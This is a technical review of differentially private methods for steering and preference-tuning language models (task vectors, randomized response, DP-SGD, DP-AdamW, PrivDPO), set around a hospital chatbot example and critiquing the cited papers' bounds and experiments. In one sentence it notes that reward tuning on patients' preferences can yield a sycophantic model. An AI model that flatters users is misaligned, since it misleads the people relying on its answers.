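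They also point out that using a small random subset of a large dataset strengthens the privacy guarantee. If the vector uses 4% of the records, an ε of 6 for the subset counts as about 2.8 for the whole dataset. But subsampling mainly saves computation, and averaging all the data is better when it is available. With 12,500 reviews and a total ε of about 3, using them all would need less than a tenth of the noise that a subset of 500 needs.

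### Task vectors for images

*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) describes another variant, which works with images. The method feeds groups of solved examples to a vision-language model and records the outputs of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. It clips each group's outputs, averages them across groups and adds noise to the average. When the model answers new questions, the noisy average replaces the outputs of selected heads.

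On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photos, the unmodified Qwen-VL model scored 35.4%, the noise-free method 54.6% and the private method 50.4% at ε = 1. Ngong and colleagues describe this as retaining 92% of the performance, which is the private method's score divided by the noise-free method's. The private method retained 78% of the noise-free method's improvement over the unmodified model.

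That is still surprisingly high for the amount of noise. They average 100 groups of nine examples and clip the output of each of 32 layers to length 1. At a width of 4,096, the noise vector in each layer is then about 13 times as long as the longest possible average. It should be even longer, because their sensitivity formula leaves out a factor of 2 for replacing one record with another. With the noise they used, the guaranteed ε is slightly more than 2.

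Some of the gain may come from choosing which heads to replace. The version that scored 50.4% on VizWiz learned which heads to replace from labeled questions in another dataset, which didn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Ngong and colleagues also report stable accuracy with anywhere from 50 to 1,000 groups, even though the noise shrinks by a factor of 20 over that range. However, accuracy on VizWiz approached the noise-free score as ε rose to 5, so the private averages probably matter somewhat. Putting pure noise in the selected heads would be a simple way to measure how much.

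### What public data is worth to the hospital

A few public records can give a more accurate average than many private ones with noise added, if both come from the same distribution. With exactly calibrated noise at ε = 0.4, the average of the hospital's thousand private conversations has a squared error of 0.74, while the average of two public conversations would have a squared error of at most 0.5.

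Even with public data, privacy still limits how much the remaining private records can contribute. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) proves a lower bound for estimating a mean from both kinds of data, again by fingerprinting. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) proves one for the local model by extending Duchi and Rogers's argument. At ε = 0.4 in 4,096 dimensions, a thousand locally private records contribute about 0.04 times as much as one public record, ignoring constants.

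Synthetic questions are easier to get than public patient conversations, but they come from a different distribution. If the steering vector computed from them is a distance b from the true mean, writing more questions won't reduce b. The hospital can still blend this vector with the noisy private one. If N is the expected squared length of the noise, the best weight for the private vector is b²/(b² + N). With b = 0.5 and N = 0.74, that weight is about 0.25. Blending then reduces the expected squared error from 0.74 to 0.19 and the length of the noise from 0.86 to 0.22.

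The hospital can also estimate b² without using more of its privacy budget, by subtracting N from the squared distance between the noisy vector and the synthetic one. In 4,096 dimensions, the estimate would be 0.25, give or take about 0.02. But the synthetic vector alone has a squared error of 0.25, and adding the thousand private conversations lowers it only to 0.19.

Compression could help more. Suppose the hospital used public data to choose 64 directions that contain 80% of the squared length of the true mean, which has length 0.5. Projecting the private differences onto these directions before adding the noise would cut the expected squared noise to about 0.01. Losing the part of the mean outside these directions would add 0.05, for a total squared error of about 0.06. Unlike a trained decoder, a fixed projection can't introduce a steering direction of its own, so any effect the vector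 has on the chatbot's behavior, apart from the effect of the noise, must come from the patients' data.

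## The least error any private preference learner can have

A preference judgment is a single bit that records which of two responses is better, whereas a steering vector is an average of long vectors. One bit is much easier to hide than 4,096 numbers, so label privacy, which protects only the judgment, can add less error than the bounds for steering suggest. Record privacy also protects the prompt and the responses, so the error again depends on the dimension.

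### Randomized response

Suppose a thousand of the hospital's patients each compare two replies from the chatbot and want to keep their choice secret, even from the hospital. With randomized response, each patient reports the true choice with probability α = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite choice otherwise. Any report is then at most α/(1 − α) = e^ε times as likely under one true choice as under the other, which is local label privacy with δ = 0.

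Let p be the probability that a patient prefers the first reply. The probability of a report in its favor is

q = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p

The flipping pulls every probability toward one half. The hospital knows α, so it can correct for this by taking the share of reports that favor the first reply, subtracting 1 − α and dividing by 2α − 1. But the division also magnifies the sampling error, and the corrected estimate has variance

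q(1 − q) / (n(2α − 1)²)

With the true choices, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. If patients divide almost evenly, q(1 − q) and p(1 − p) are both about 1/4, so n flipped judgments carry as much information as

n(2α − 1)² = n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

true ones. This is the effective sample size, and for small ε it is about nε²/4. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, train on 38,821 pairs of responses from a public dataset of judgments about helpfulness. The table shows what that many judgments are worth, and what the hospital's thousand are worth:

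| ε | Chance of reporting the true choice | Effective size of 1,000 | Effective size of 38,821 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 60 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 210 | 8,300 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 580 | 22,500 |

These figures overstate what the judgments are worth when people mostly agree, because few true judgments then go against the majority and the flipping adds many that do. If 88% of people prefer the same response, as they do at a reward difference of 2, the 38,821 judgments are worth about 1,000 at ε = 0.5, not 2,300. If 99% agree, they are worth about 100.

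### Bounds under label privacy

To find out what the lost information does to the tuned model, Wu and colleagues use the objective of preference tuning, J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Their measure of error is the gap J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the model with the highest possible J. (They write their bounds with the inverse of β. The formulas here keep β as the strength of the KL penalty.)

Their algorithm first fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, using the formula for q to account for the flipping. It then lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data say little about, so that the tuned model doesn't favor a response merely because of an overestimate. Finally, it computes the tuned model from the adjusted rewards, as in ordinary RLHF. Apart from a small approximation term and the dependence on the failure probability, the gap is at most a constant times

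D² · e^B · log N / (β · n(2α − 1)²)

Privacy affects this bound only through the effective sample size. The bound falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n because, near the best model, an error in the reward changes J by only about the square of that error.

N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely, so log N measures how much there is to learn. For a linear reward model with d features, log N is roughly proportional to d. The factor 1/β appears because a weak KL penalty lets errors in the reward shift the tuned model further.

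B is the width of the range of possible rewards. When one response is far better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so more judgments add little information about how much better it is. This effect produces the factor e^B. Wu and colleagues clip rewards to between −5 and 5 in their experiment, so B is 10 and e^B is about 22,000.

D² measures coverage. The judged responses come from the reference model, so the data contain little about responses that this model rarely gives. A simpler measure is the coverage coefficient:

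C = max over x and a of π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

Suppose the best model gives a careful reply to a question half the time, and the reference model gives that reply 1% of the time. Then C is at least 50, and only about one in fifty judged pairs for that question includes the careful reply.

D² looks at reward functions instead of probabilities. It compares how much two candidate functions can disagree on the best model's responses with how much they disagree, on average, on the reference model's. The comparison first subtracts the average disagreement for each prompt, which has no effect on which response people prefer. (The printed definition lets the subtracted amount depend on the response, which would make D² zero. The proof needs one amount per prompt.)

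For the lower bound, Wu and colleagues consider every method that learns from ε-private judgments. On some problem with coverage coefficient at most C, the expected gap is at least a constant times the smaller of

C · log N / (β(e^ε − 1)²n) and √(C · log N) / ((e^ε − 1)√n)

For large n, the first expression is smaller. When ε is at most 1, it depends on n and ε in the same way as the upper bound, so randomized response is the best possible mechanism up to the other factors. The gap between the bounds widens at larger ε, because the ratio of their privacy factors is (e^ε + 1)², which is about 14 at ε = 1 and 70 at ε = 2.

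### Why no method can do better

The proof uses a family of 2^S problems that differ only in S hidden signs, one for each of S equally likely prompts. Each prompt has a common response and a rare one, which the reference model gives with probability 1/C. The prompt's sign determines whether the rare response's reward goes up or down by b. Wu and colleagues set the other rewards so that, without this shift, the best model would give each response half the time.

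A learner has to get the signs right, because if it produces the same model for both signs at some prompt, the two gaps there add up to at least b²/(8β) when b is small. Few records help determine the sign at a given prompt. Only one record in S involves that prompt, and only about 2/C of those records compare the rare response with the common one.

Privacy reduces the information in even these records. A result by Duchi and colleagues limits how well an ε-private judgment can distinguish two possibilities, which here caps the information per record at about (e^ε − 1)²b²/(SC). Wu and colleagues choose b² = SC/((e^ε − 1)²n), so that the n records together supply about one unit of information on each sign.

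Assouad's lemma then implies that every learner gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong on some corner of the hypercube. The average gap is therefore of order b²/β, and setting S = log N gives the first expression in the lower bound.

The same problems show that the upper and lower bounds don't fully match. For this family, D² is about SC/2, so the upper bound contains S²C where the lower bound contains SC. Apart from e^B, the two bounds differ by a factor of about log N. For a model with thousands of features, this is a large gap in the theory of how error depends on dimension.

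Collecting new judgments during training makes coverage less of a problem, because the responses come from the model as it improves. Wu and colleagues prove that the total gap over T rounds then grows only as log T for a fixed, finite set of candidate reward functions. The factor 1/(2α − 1)² remains, and they note that such algorithms often require too much computation to run when there are many candidates.

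### Estimating the reward with or without a trusted holder

An earlier paper bounded the error in the reward model itself. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, assume that the reward is linear, r(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩, where φ is a known list of d features, such as the last hidden layer of a language model. Under local label privacy, they prove that the expected squared error in predicted reward differences, averaged over the training pairs, is at least of order

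d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n)

A method based on randomized response achieves this rate for small ε, apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove a bound for maximum likelihood only when ε exceeded a threshold set by the size of the rewards. They therefore designed a loss that works at every ε. Its average gradient is 2α − 1 times the gradient on the true judgments. Wu and colleagues later used a different proof to remove the threshold for maximum likelihood.

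If the patients trust the hospital with their judgments, it can add noise once, to the training objective, instead of randomizing each judgment. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the parameter error due to privacy then falls as 1/(εn), compared with 1/(ε√n) for randomized response at small ε. Sampling error falls as 1/√n, so, as with averages, more data makes the privacy error small by comparison only when there is a trusted holder. Their upper and lower bounds for the trusted-holder case differ by a factor of order d, so how the privacy error depends on the dimension d is unsettled.

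### Protecting the whole record

Cho and Sun study record privacy with a trusted holder and a linear reward model. Their method trains only the reward model privately and then computes the tuned model from it without using the data again. With high probability, the gap is at most of order

(1/β) · (d/n + d/(n²ε²))

up to logarithmic factors. Cho and Sun conclude that privacy becomes negligible once n exceeds 1/ε². At ε = 0.4 that would be just over six records, which is far too good to be true for a model with 4,096 features.

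The explanation is that the bound depends on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the feature differences vary, and they treat λ as a constant. If no feature vector is longer than L, the d eigenvalues add up to at most 2L², so λ can't exceed 2L²/d. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same point about the corresponding constant in their own bounds.

Putting this largest possible λ into Cho and Sun's proof multiplies the sampling term by d and the privacy term by d². The crossover then moves from 1/ε² to d/ε², or about 26,000 records at ε = 0.4 and d = 4096. The theorem also requires n ≥ (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ), where ρ is the failure probability. At ρ = 5%, this is at least 740,000 records.

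Their minimax lower bound covers every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm with ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ ε, once n is at least a constant times d. For a fixed β and up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case expected gap is at least of order

max{ d/n, min( 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ) }

The first term is the limit without privacy. The inner minimum is the cost of privacy, and it switches from 1/(nε) to d/(n²ε²) when n passes d/ε. If ε is below 1/d, this gives three regimes:

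| Number of records | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| From d to d/ε | d/(n²ε²) | 1/(nε) |
| From d/ε to 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| Above 1/ε² | d/n | d/n |

In the first regime the bounds don't match, and Cho and Sun don't claim that their method is optimal there. They describe it as optimal in the middle regime, where privacy dominates the error, but that regime exists only for ε below 1/d, which is 0.00024 for 4,096 features. At ε = 0.0001, it covers 41 million to 100 million records. For any ε above 1/d, the privacy terms in the lower bound are smaller than d/n, so at the privacy budgets people use, the theorem gives only the limit that already applies without privacy.

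The proof, which uses only two problems, shows why the bound is so weak. Both problems have the same d equally likely prompts, each with two responses. The responses are equally good at every prompt except one, where their rewards differ by b, and the better response in one problem is the worse one in the other. Only about n/d records involve that prompt, so one can pair datasets from the two problems so that they differ in about (n/d) · tanh(b/2) records on average.

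Under DP, an algorithm can't reliably tell apart datasets that differ in far fewer than 1/ε records. Cho and Sun therefore set b to a small constant times d/(nε), which forces any private algorithm to favor the wrong response with at least constant probability. That mistake costs at least

(β/d) · log cosh(b/(2β))

The loss grows as b² when b is small and as b when b is large, which produces the two privacy terms. This argument accounts for an error on one of the d prompts. The hypercube argument accounts for errors on all d prompts at once, so it gives a stronger dependence on dimension.

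The upper bound also doesn't apply to the two problems. The theorem requires λ > 0, so the features have to vary in every direction, but in these problems they vary in only one. The table therefore compares bounds for different classes of problems, and their agreement doesn't prove that the method is optimal for either class.

Chowdhury and colleagues cite a stronger lower bound by Cai and colleagues for learners that keep features as well as labels private. For features of length about √d, the bound on squared parameter error has a sampling term of d/n and a privacy term of d²/(n²ε²). These are equal at n = d/ε², the same crossover as in the corrected upper bound. The bound applies to parameter error, not the gap in J, but it makes d/ε² a more credible estimate than 1/ε² of how many records are needed before record privacy adds relatively little error. The hospital's thousand records are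 far fewer than d/ε².

### When privacy comes for free

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, conclude that privacy comes "for free" in large datasets. They study label privacy with a trusted holder and aim to pick the best response to each prompt from a fixed list. For each pair of responses people compared, their private algorithm, DP-RL-LOW, computes how often the first response won and adds Gaussian noise to that rate. It then combines the noisy rates to estimate the differences in reward.

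Without noise, the average reward lost through wrong picks is at most exp(−n/(kH)) for large n, where k is a constant and H measures how hard the problem is. H is large if some worse response has nearly the same reward as the best one, or if the data contain little information about the difference. With noise, n/(kH) is replaced by a constant times the smaller of n/H and (n/H_DP)², where H_DP also depends on the privacy budget. The second expression grows faster with n, so once n exceeds H_DP²/H, the exponent is of the same order as without privacy.

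This is consistent with the lower bounds. Chen and Tan hold one problem fixed as n grows, so the difference between the best and second-best response stays the same while the noise shrinks. A minimax bound is for the hardest problem at each n. In Wu and colleagues' proof, the hidden reward differences shrink as 1/√n, which keeps their signs hard to identify however much data there is.

The least error also depends on whether there is a trusted holder of the data. With randomized response, which doesn't need one, matching the error of a non-private learner at ε = 0.5 takes about 17 times as many judgments, at any sample size.

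The required n can be very large. Suppose the data contain K different comparisons, each appearing equally often, and none of them helps to predict another. The condition n > H_DP²/H then becomes n > K · ln(1.25/δ)/ε², up to a constant. For closely matched responses, comparing the noise with the sampling error directly gives a constant of about 8. At ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.0002, the noise is then smaller than the sampling error only after about 440 judgments of the same two responses to the same prompt.

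Preference datasets for chatbots usually contain each pair of replies only once. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, but the noise added to one based on a single judgment would have a standard deviation of about 10. A hospital could therefore realistically get privacy with little extra error if it asked thousands of patients to compare the same few replies, but not if it collected a different comparison from each patient. A reward model can use shared features to pool evidence across comparisons, but this algorithm adds separate noise to every pair before pooling.

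Chen and Tan prove that if the compared pairs don't determine the reward difference between two responses, no algorithm, private or not, can drive the loss to zero on every such problem, however much data it has.

### What average reward leaves out

A bound on the gap doesn't necessarily guarantee any improvement over the untouched model, π₀. If rewards span a range of B, the untouched model's gap is at most B²/(8β). The worst-case gap after private tuning is of order C·d/(β · n_eff), where n_eff is the effective sample size. The factor 1/β cancels when the two are compared, so n_eff must be at least of order C·d/B² to guarantee that some of the intended effect survives in the worst case. With 4,096 features, C = 10 and B = 2, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants. By the table above, 38,821 flipped judgments would give an n_eff below this threshold at ε = 1 and above it at ε = 2.

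Even a model with a small gap can behave very differently from the best model on a particular kind of prompt. Wu and colleagues show that the gap equals β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the best one, averaged over prompts. If β is 0.1 and the gap is 0.0001, the average divergence is 0.001. If one prompt in 10,000 asks about the maximum dose of a drug, the divergence on those prompts could be as high as 10. The chatbot could then answer every such question with a reply that the best model gives once in 22,000 times.

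The same identity does limit how often a failure happens overall, because sorting replies into "dangerous" and "other" can't increase the divergence. If the best model gives a dangerous reply in 1 of 100,000 conversations, an average divergence of 0.001 allows the tuned model to give one in at most 38 of 100,000. But at the non-private rate of d/(βn), reaching the corresponding gap of 0.0001 with 4,096 features would take about 400 million judgments, again ignoring constants.

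The reward also combines everything people like about a reply into a single number, so a tuned model can lose some caution about doses and make up for it with a friendlier tone without changing the gap. If patients tend to prefer replies that flatter them, the best model by this measure is sycophantic, and a smaller gap means more sycophancy.

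## Private preference tuning methods and their measured results

A developer can add privacy noise to the preference judgments before training, to the gradients during training, or only to the reward model. This choice determines whether the privacy guarantee covers only a person's judgment or the whole conversation, and how many values the noise changes.

### Noisy labels

Randomized response flips some of the preference judgments before training. It protects only the judgments, but training on the flipped data counts as post-processing, so it can make any number of passes without further privacy loss.

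Wu and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They first trained it on preferred responses by ordinary supervised learning, which gives the untouched model for this comparison. They then flipped judgments on 38,821 pairs of responses, fitted a reward model with a correction for the flipping, and trained the language model against that reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. These are the win rates on 2,313 held-out pairs:

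| Model | Win rate | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 53.8% | – |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% | −5% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% | 10% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 60.7% | 42% |
| Non-private DPO | 70.4% | 100% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so only the model at ε = 2 is clearly better than the original model. At ε = 0.1, the flipped judgments carry about as much information as 97 true ones, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues write that their method retains competitive utility, but that overstates the result at ε = 0.5.

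But the shares probably overstate the damage from noise, because the non-private baseline is a different algorithm. At ε = 2, the noisy judgments carry as much information as up to 22,500 true ones, more than half of the dataset. Losing the rest would probably not remove more than half of the improvement. Some of the 10-point gap to DPO probably comes from the PPO stage, which used only 500 rounds of 16 short responses, or from the deliberate underestimation of uncertain rewards. Running the same pipeline on the true judgments would separate these effects from the effect of noise.

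The privacy guarantee may also be incomplete, because the supervised and preference stages seem to use the same conversations. The supervised stage used 38,821 training examples and 4,413 validation examples. The preference data has 38,821 training pairs, plus 2,100 validation and 2,313 test pairs, which also add up to 4,413. If the conversations are the same, the supervised stage trained on the true preferred responses without noise, and the stated ε doesn't cover what that stage reveals about the judgments.

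### Noisy gradients

To protect the prompt and the responses as well, developers usually add noise to the gradients, which give the direction in which each example would change the model's weights. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, it picks a random batch of B examples, computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each, shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, and updates the weights θ with the noisy average:

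θ ← θ − η · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + ξ ]

Here η is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to C. A record can affect the model only through its clipped gradient, so the noise hides the whole record. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss over all steps.

Clipping also distorts the average gradient, because examples with large gradients lose the most influence. Other things being equal, the DPO gradient is larger when the model favors the response the person rejected. Clipping would therefore tend to weaken the patients' strongest corrections in the hospital's data.

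Cho and Sun argue that clipping is especially harmful when a developer trains the language model directly. The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, which has no general upper limit because the probability π can be close to zero. The clipping threshold C therefore has no natural value, and a low C distorts many gradients while a high C requires more noise.

The division by π makes the problem look worse than it is for language models. These models compute each token's probability with a softmax, whose derivative shrinks with the probability. The gradient with respect to the model's raw token scores therefore never exceeds √2 per token, however unlikely the token is. But the gradient with respect to the weights adds up contributions from every token and passes through many layers, so developers don't know a useful upper limit in advance and have to clip the gradient.

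Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the 161,000 dialogues in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They measured the reward margin, which is the average difference in DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀), between the preferred and the rejected response. They also measured reward accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. At ε = 16, a very weak guarantee, DP-SGD reached a margin of 0.01 and an accuracy of 55%, compared with 0.39 and 64% for non-private DPO. The margin is zero before training, so DP-SGD retained about 3% of non-private DPO's effect on the margin.

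The number of parameters explains most of this. Jiang and colleagues set C to 1 and used a noise standard deviation of 0.37. Over 3 billion parameters, the noise has a length of about 20,000, while the sum of the 64 clipped gradients in a batch has a length of at most 64. Varying C from 0.1 to 100 brought no clear improvement, as expected when the noise scales with C. Training also took six times as long as standard DPO, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example.

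### A private version of AdamW

Developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to set each parameter's step size. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) feed clipped, noisy gradients into AdamW. The noise inflates the average of the squared gradients, so their algorithm, DP-AdamW, subtracts the noise's expected contribution.

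They report excellent results. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO, they used a public reward model to score answers to 300 prompts:

| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.598 | 1.493 | 1.702 | 1.881 | 1.880 | 1.873 |
| DP-SGD | 1.525 | 1.498 | 1.589 | 1.686 | 1.612 | 1.647 |

They conclude that budgets between ε = 2 and ε = 5 balance privacy and performance well. By these numbers, privacy at ε = 3 would not reduce performance.

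The privacy accounting doesn't support that conclusion. The algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient. This can be private, but it requires far more noise because one record may change the clipped gradient by as much as 2C instead of 2C/B, where C is the clipping limit and B is the batch size. Chen and colleagues train for three passes over the data (epochs) and add up the privacy loss from each. For a total ε of 3, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.72 in every parameter, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 0.1. Over 8 billion parameters, the noise would be more than 600,000 times as long as the gradient. Training on such updates could not plausibly match training without noise.

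The experiments may therefore have used much less noise. Chen and colleagues write that they tracked privacy with the moments accountant, which gives tighter bounds when each batch is a random sample, but they write elsewhere that their way of sampling limits the use of such methods. Their noise formula is also missing a factor of √2. The correction to the squared gradients subtracts σ², but the noise has variance σ²C², so with C = 0.1 it subtracts 100 times the correct amount. The algorithm replaces negative results with zero, so as printed it would lose the separate step sizes that distinguish Adam from gradient descent with momentum.

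The scores are also implausible. At ε = 0, the output can't depend on the data, yet every combination of model and optimizer scored higher there than at ε = 1. For DeepSeek-7B, PPO scored exactly 0.0250 below DPO at all eight privacy budgets, with both DP-Adam and DP-SGD. Separate training runs would not differ by the same amount to four decimal places sixteen times. These results shouldn't count as evidence that privacy does little harm to performance.

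### Privacy only in the reward model

Cho and Sun protect the whole record but keep the noise out of the language model. They run DP-SGD on a reward model that consists of one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. If feature vectors have length at most L, gradients have length at most 2L, so the developer can set the clipping threshold C to 2L without clipping changing any gradient.

In best-of-N sampling, the unmodified model generates N candidate replies to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest private reward. Each answer therefore takes about N times as much compute to generate.

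Best-of-N also limits how much harm the noise can do. The system can return a dangerous reply only if at least one of the N candidates is dangerous, so the probability of a dangerous reply is at most N times the untouched model's. If the untouched model suggests a dangerous dose in 1 of 100,000 conversations, best-of-16 does so in at most 16 of 100,000, even if the reward model's scores are pure noise. Training with noisy gradients or flipped labels doesn't have this limit. But best-of-N can't return a careful reply if the untouched model never writes one.

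Cho and Sun tested the approach with Gemma-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 32,000 training pairs and 8,000 test pairs from HH-RLHF. They compared it with two methods that put noise in the language model. DP-DPO applies DP-SGD to the DPO loss. DP-RLHF trains a private reward model on half of the data and uses the other half for a private update of the language model in the style of PPO. Both train about 102,000 parameters in small add-on matrices (LoRA), compared with 2,049 parameters in the private reward model. This is how often each method ranked the preferred response higher:

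| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| DP-RLHF | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Cho and Sun score the reward model by its rewards but the other methods by the total log-probability of each response, so the rows measure different things. That total tends to favor short responses and doesn't account for changes from the untouched model's probabilities. DPO's implicit reward, which corrects for the untouched model, would have been the natural score for DP-DPO. There is also no result for the untouched model or for non-private training, so we can't calculate the share of the effect retained for any row.

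The private reward model seems to have learned something, since its 59% accuracy is well above chance. Accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which Cho and Sun attribute to the limits of a linear layer on fixed features. The sample size fits this explanation, since they had 32,000 records and the crossover of order d/ε² for 2,048 features is about 8,200 at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants. But accuracy at ranking existing responses doesn't show how much best-of-N selection improves replies, and they didn't measure that improvement over the test set.

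### Ending up worse than the untouched model

A private method can waste the data, or it can leave the developer with a worse model than before. Cho and Sun counted how often the second outcome occurred, in simulations with seven features and ε = 1. Each simulation compared the tuned policy with the reference policy by average true reward minus the KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of 30 trials in which the tuned policy was worse:

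| KL strength (β) | Judgments | Private reward model | DP-DPO | DP-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 500 | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 500 | 13% | 17% | 47% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 100 judgments, the private reward model usually made things worse at every β. Sampling error may account for some of these failures, but the table has no non-private method for comparison, so it can't separate that error from the effect of privacy noise. With 1,000 judgments, the private reward model usually did not make things worse, while DP-DPO failed every time under the strongest KL penalty.

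Cho and Sun see this as support for keeping noise out of the policy. Clipping doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures, because raising C made both DP-DPO and DP-RLHF worse at β = 2. The KL penalty is a simpler explanation. If the policies are log-linear in the same features as the reward, DPO at β = 1 is the same optimization problem as fitting the reward model, and the two methods performed almost equally there. Deriving a policy from a reward model divides errors in the reward by β, but DPO fits the policy parameters directly, so their errors aren't divided. For errors of the same size, DP-DPO would then lose about β² times as much as the private reward model, which is four times as much at β = 2 and a quarter as much at β = 0.5.

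The advantage of a private reward model therefore depends on β, and with 100 judgments at β = 0.5, DP-DPO did better. Wu et al. and Jiang et al. both use β = 0.1 in their language models. The threshold from the simulations can't be applied directly to those models because the scale of the rewards also matters, but the simulations don't establish that DP-DPO would be the riskier choice at β = 0.1.

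### Noise along one axis

PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, protects only the judgment, like randomized response. It adds randomness during training instead of beforehand. The method relies on a simple fact about DPO. For a prompt x with preferred response a_w and rejected response a_l, let

v = ∇log π(a_w|x) − ∇log π(a_l|x)

The DPO gradient is then −βψv, where ψ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards currently give to the wrong order. If the person had chosen the other response, the two responses would swap roles and the gradient would be −β(ψ − 1)v. Reversing the judgment changes only the number multiplying v, so the gradient stays on the same line.

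Jiang and colleagues call this line the preference axis. Anyone who knows the text and the current model can compute this axis, so it reveals nothing about the judgment. Hiding the judgment therefore requires randomness in only one direction per example, rather than noise in billions of directions.

PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + c, with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − c, with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

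where c = 1/(e^ε − 1). Reversing the judgment leaves the same two possible gradients but swaps their probabilities, so the probability of any gradient changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The average of the two values is exactly ψ, so the expected gradient is the same as in ordinary DPO.

At the start of training, ψ is 1/2. With ε = 1, it becomes 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the other 27%. Examples with the negative value push the model toward the response that the person rejected, and the others push too hard in the right direction to compensate. The developer multiplies each example's loss by the new value divided by ψ. This needs no separate gradients, so PrivDPO takes hardly any longer than ordinary DPO.

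PrivDPO is closer to randomized response than it looks. If h is the difference in implicit reward in favor of the response that the randomized judgment prefers, its gradient is exactly the gradient of

−log s(h) − c·h

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on a flipped judgment, and the second corrects the bias from flipping. Chowdhury and colleagues' loss for reward models makes the same correction, apart from a constant factor. The DPO formula removes the bias using only post-processing of the flipped preferences, although Jiang and colleagues write that removing it takes more than simple post-processing.

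Patients could flip their own judgments before sending them, so they wouldn't have to trust the hospital. Jiang and colleagues also add up the privacy loss over repeated passes through the data, which is necessary when each pass uses new randomness. If the hospital reused the same flipped judgments, further passes would add no privacy loss, but they might hurt the model. The training loss falls without limit as h grows, so a model that memorizes the flipped judgments can keep lowering it by becoming more confident in them.

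Jiang and colleagues also avoid the leak that seems to affect Wu and colleagues' supervised stage. Their own supervised stage trains on both responses to each prompt with equal weight, so it uses no judgments.

### What PrivDPO achieved

These are the reward accuracies on HH-RLHF, after one pass over the data:

| Model | ε | Flipped labels | PrivDPO | Non-private DPO | Share retained by PrivDPO |
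|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.5 | 54.6% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 55% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1 | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 59.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 92% |

The shares assume that the untouched model's accuracy is 50%, since all implicit rewards are zero before training and its ranking would be a guess. Jiang and colleagues mostly used a single random seed and put the variation between seeds at around 1%. PrivDPO's 0.8-point advantage over flipped labels in Qwen at ε = 0.5 could therefore be due to chance, but PrivDPO was ahead in all six rows.

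They emphasize the reward margin, where PrivDPO's lead looks much larger. For Qwen at ε = 0.5, the margin is 0.154 with PrivDPO and 0.040 with flipped labels. Most of this difference is a matter of scale. Flipping moves every preference probability toward 50%, so a model that fits the flipped judgments learns smaller reward differences. When the differences are small, flipping multiplies them by roughly 2α − 1, where α is the chance of keeping the true judgment. PrivDPO undoes this shrinkage, so its margins should be about 4.1 times as large at ε = 0.5 and 2.2 times as large at ε = 1. Across three models and three datasets, they were on average 4.2 and 2.5 times as large. The model trained on flipped labels had learned much the same ranking, with smaller reward differences.

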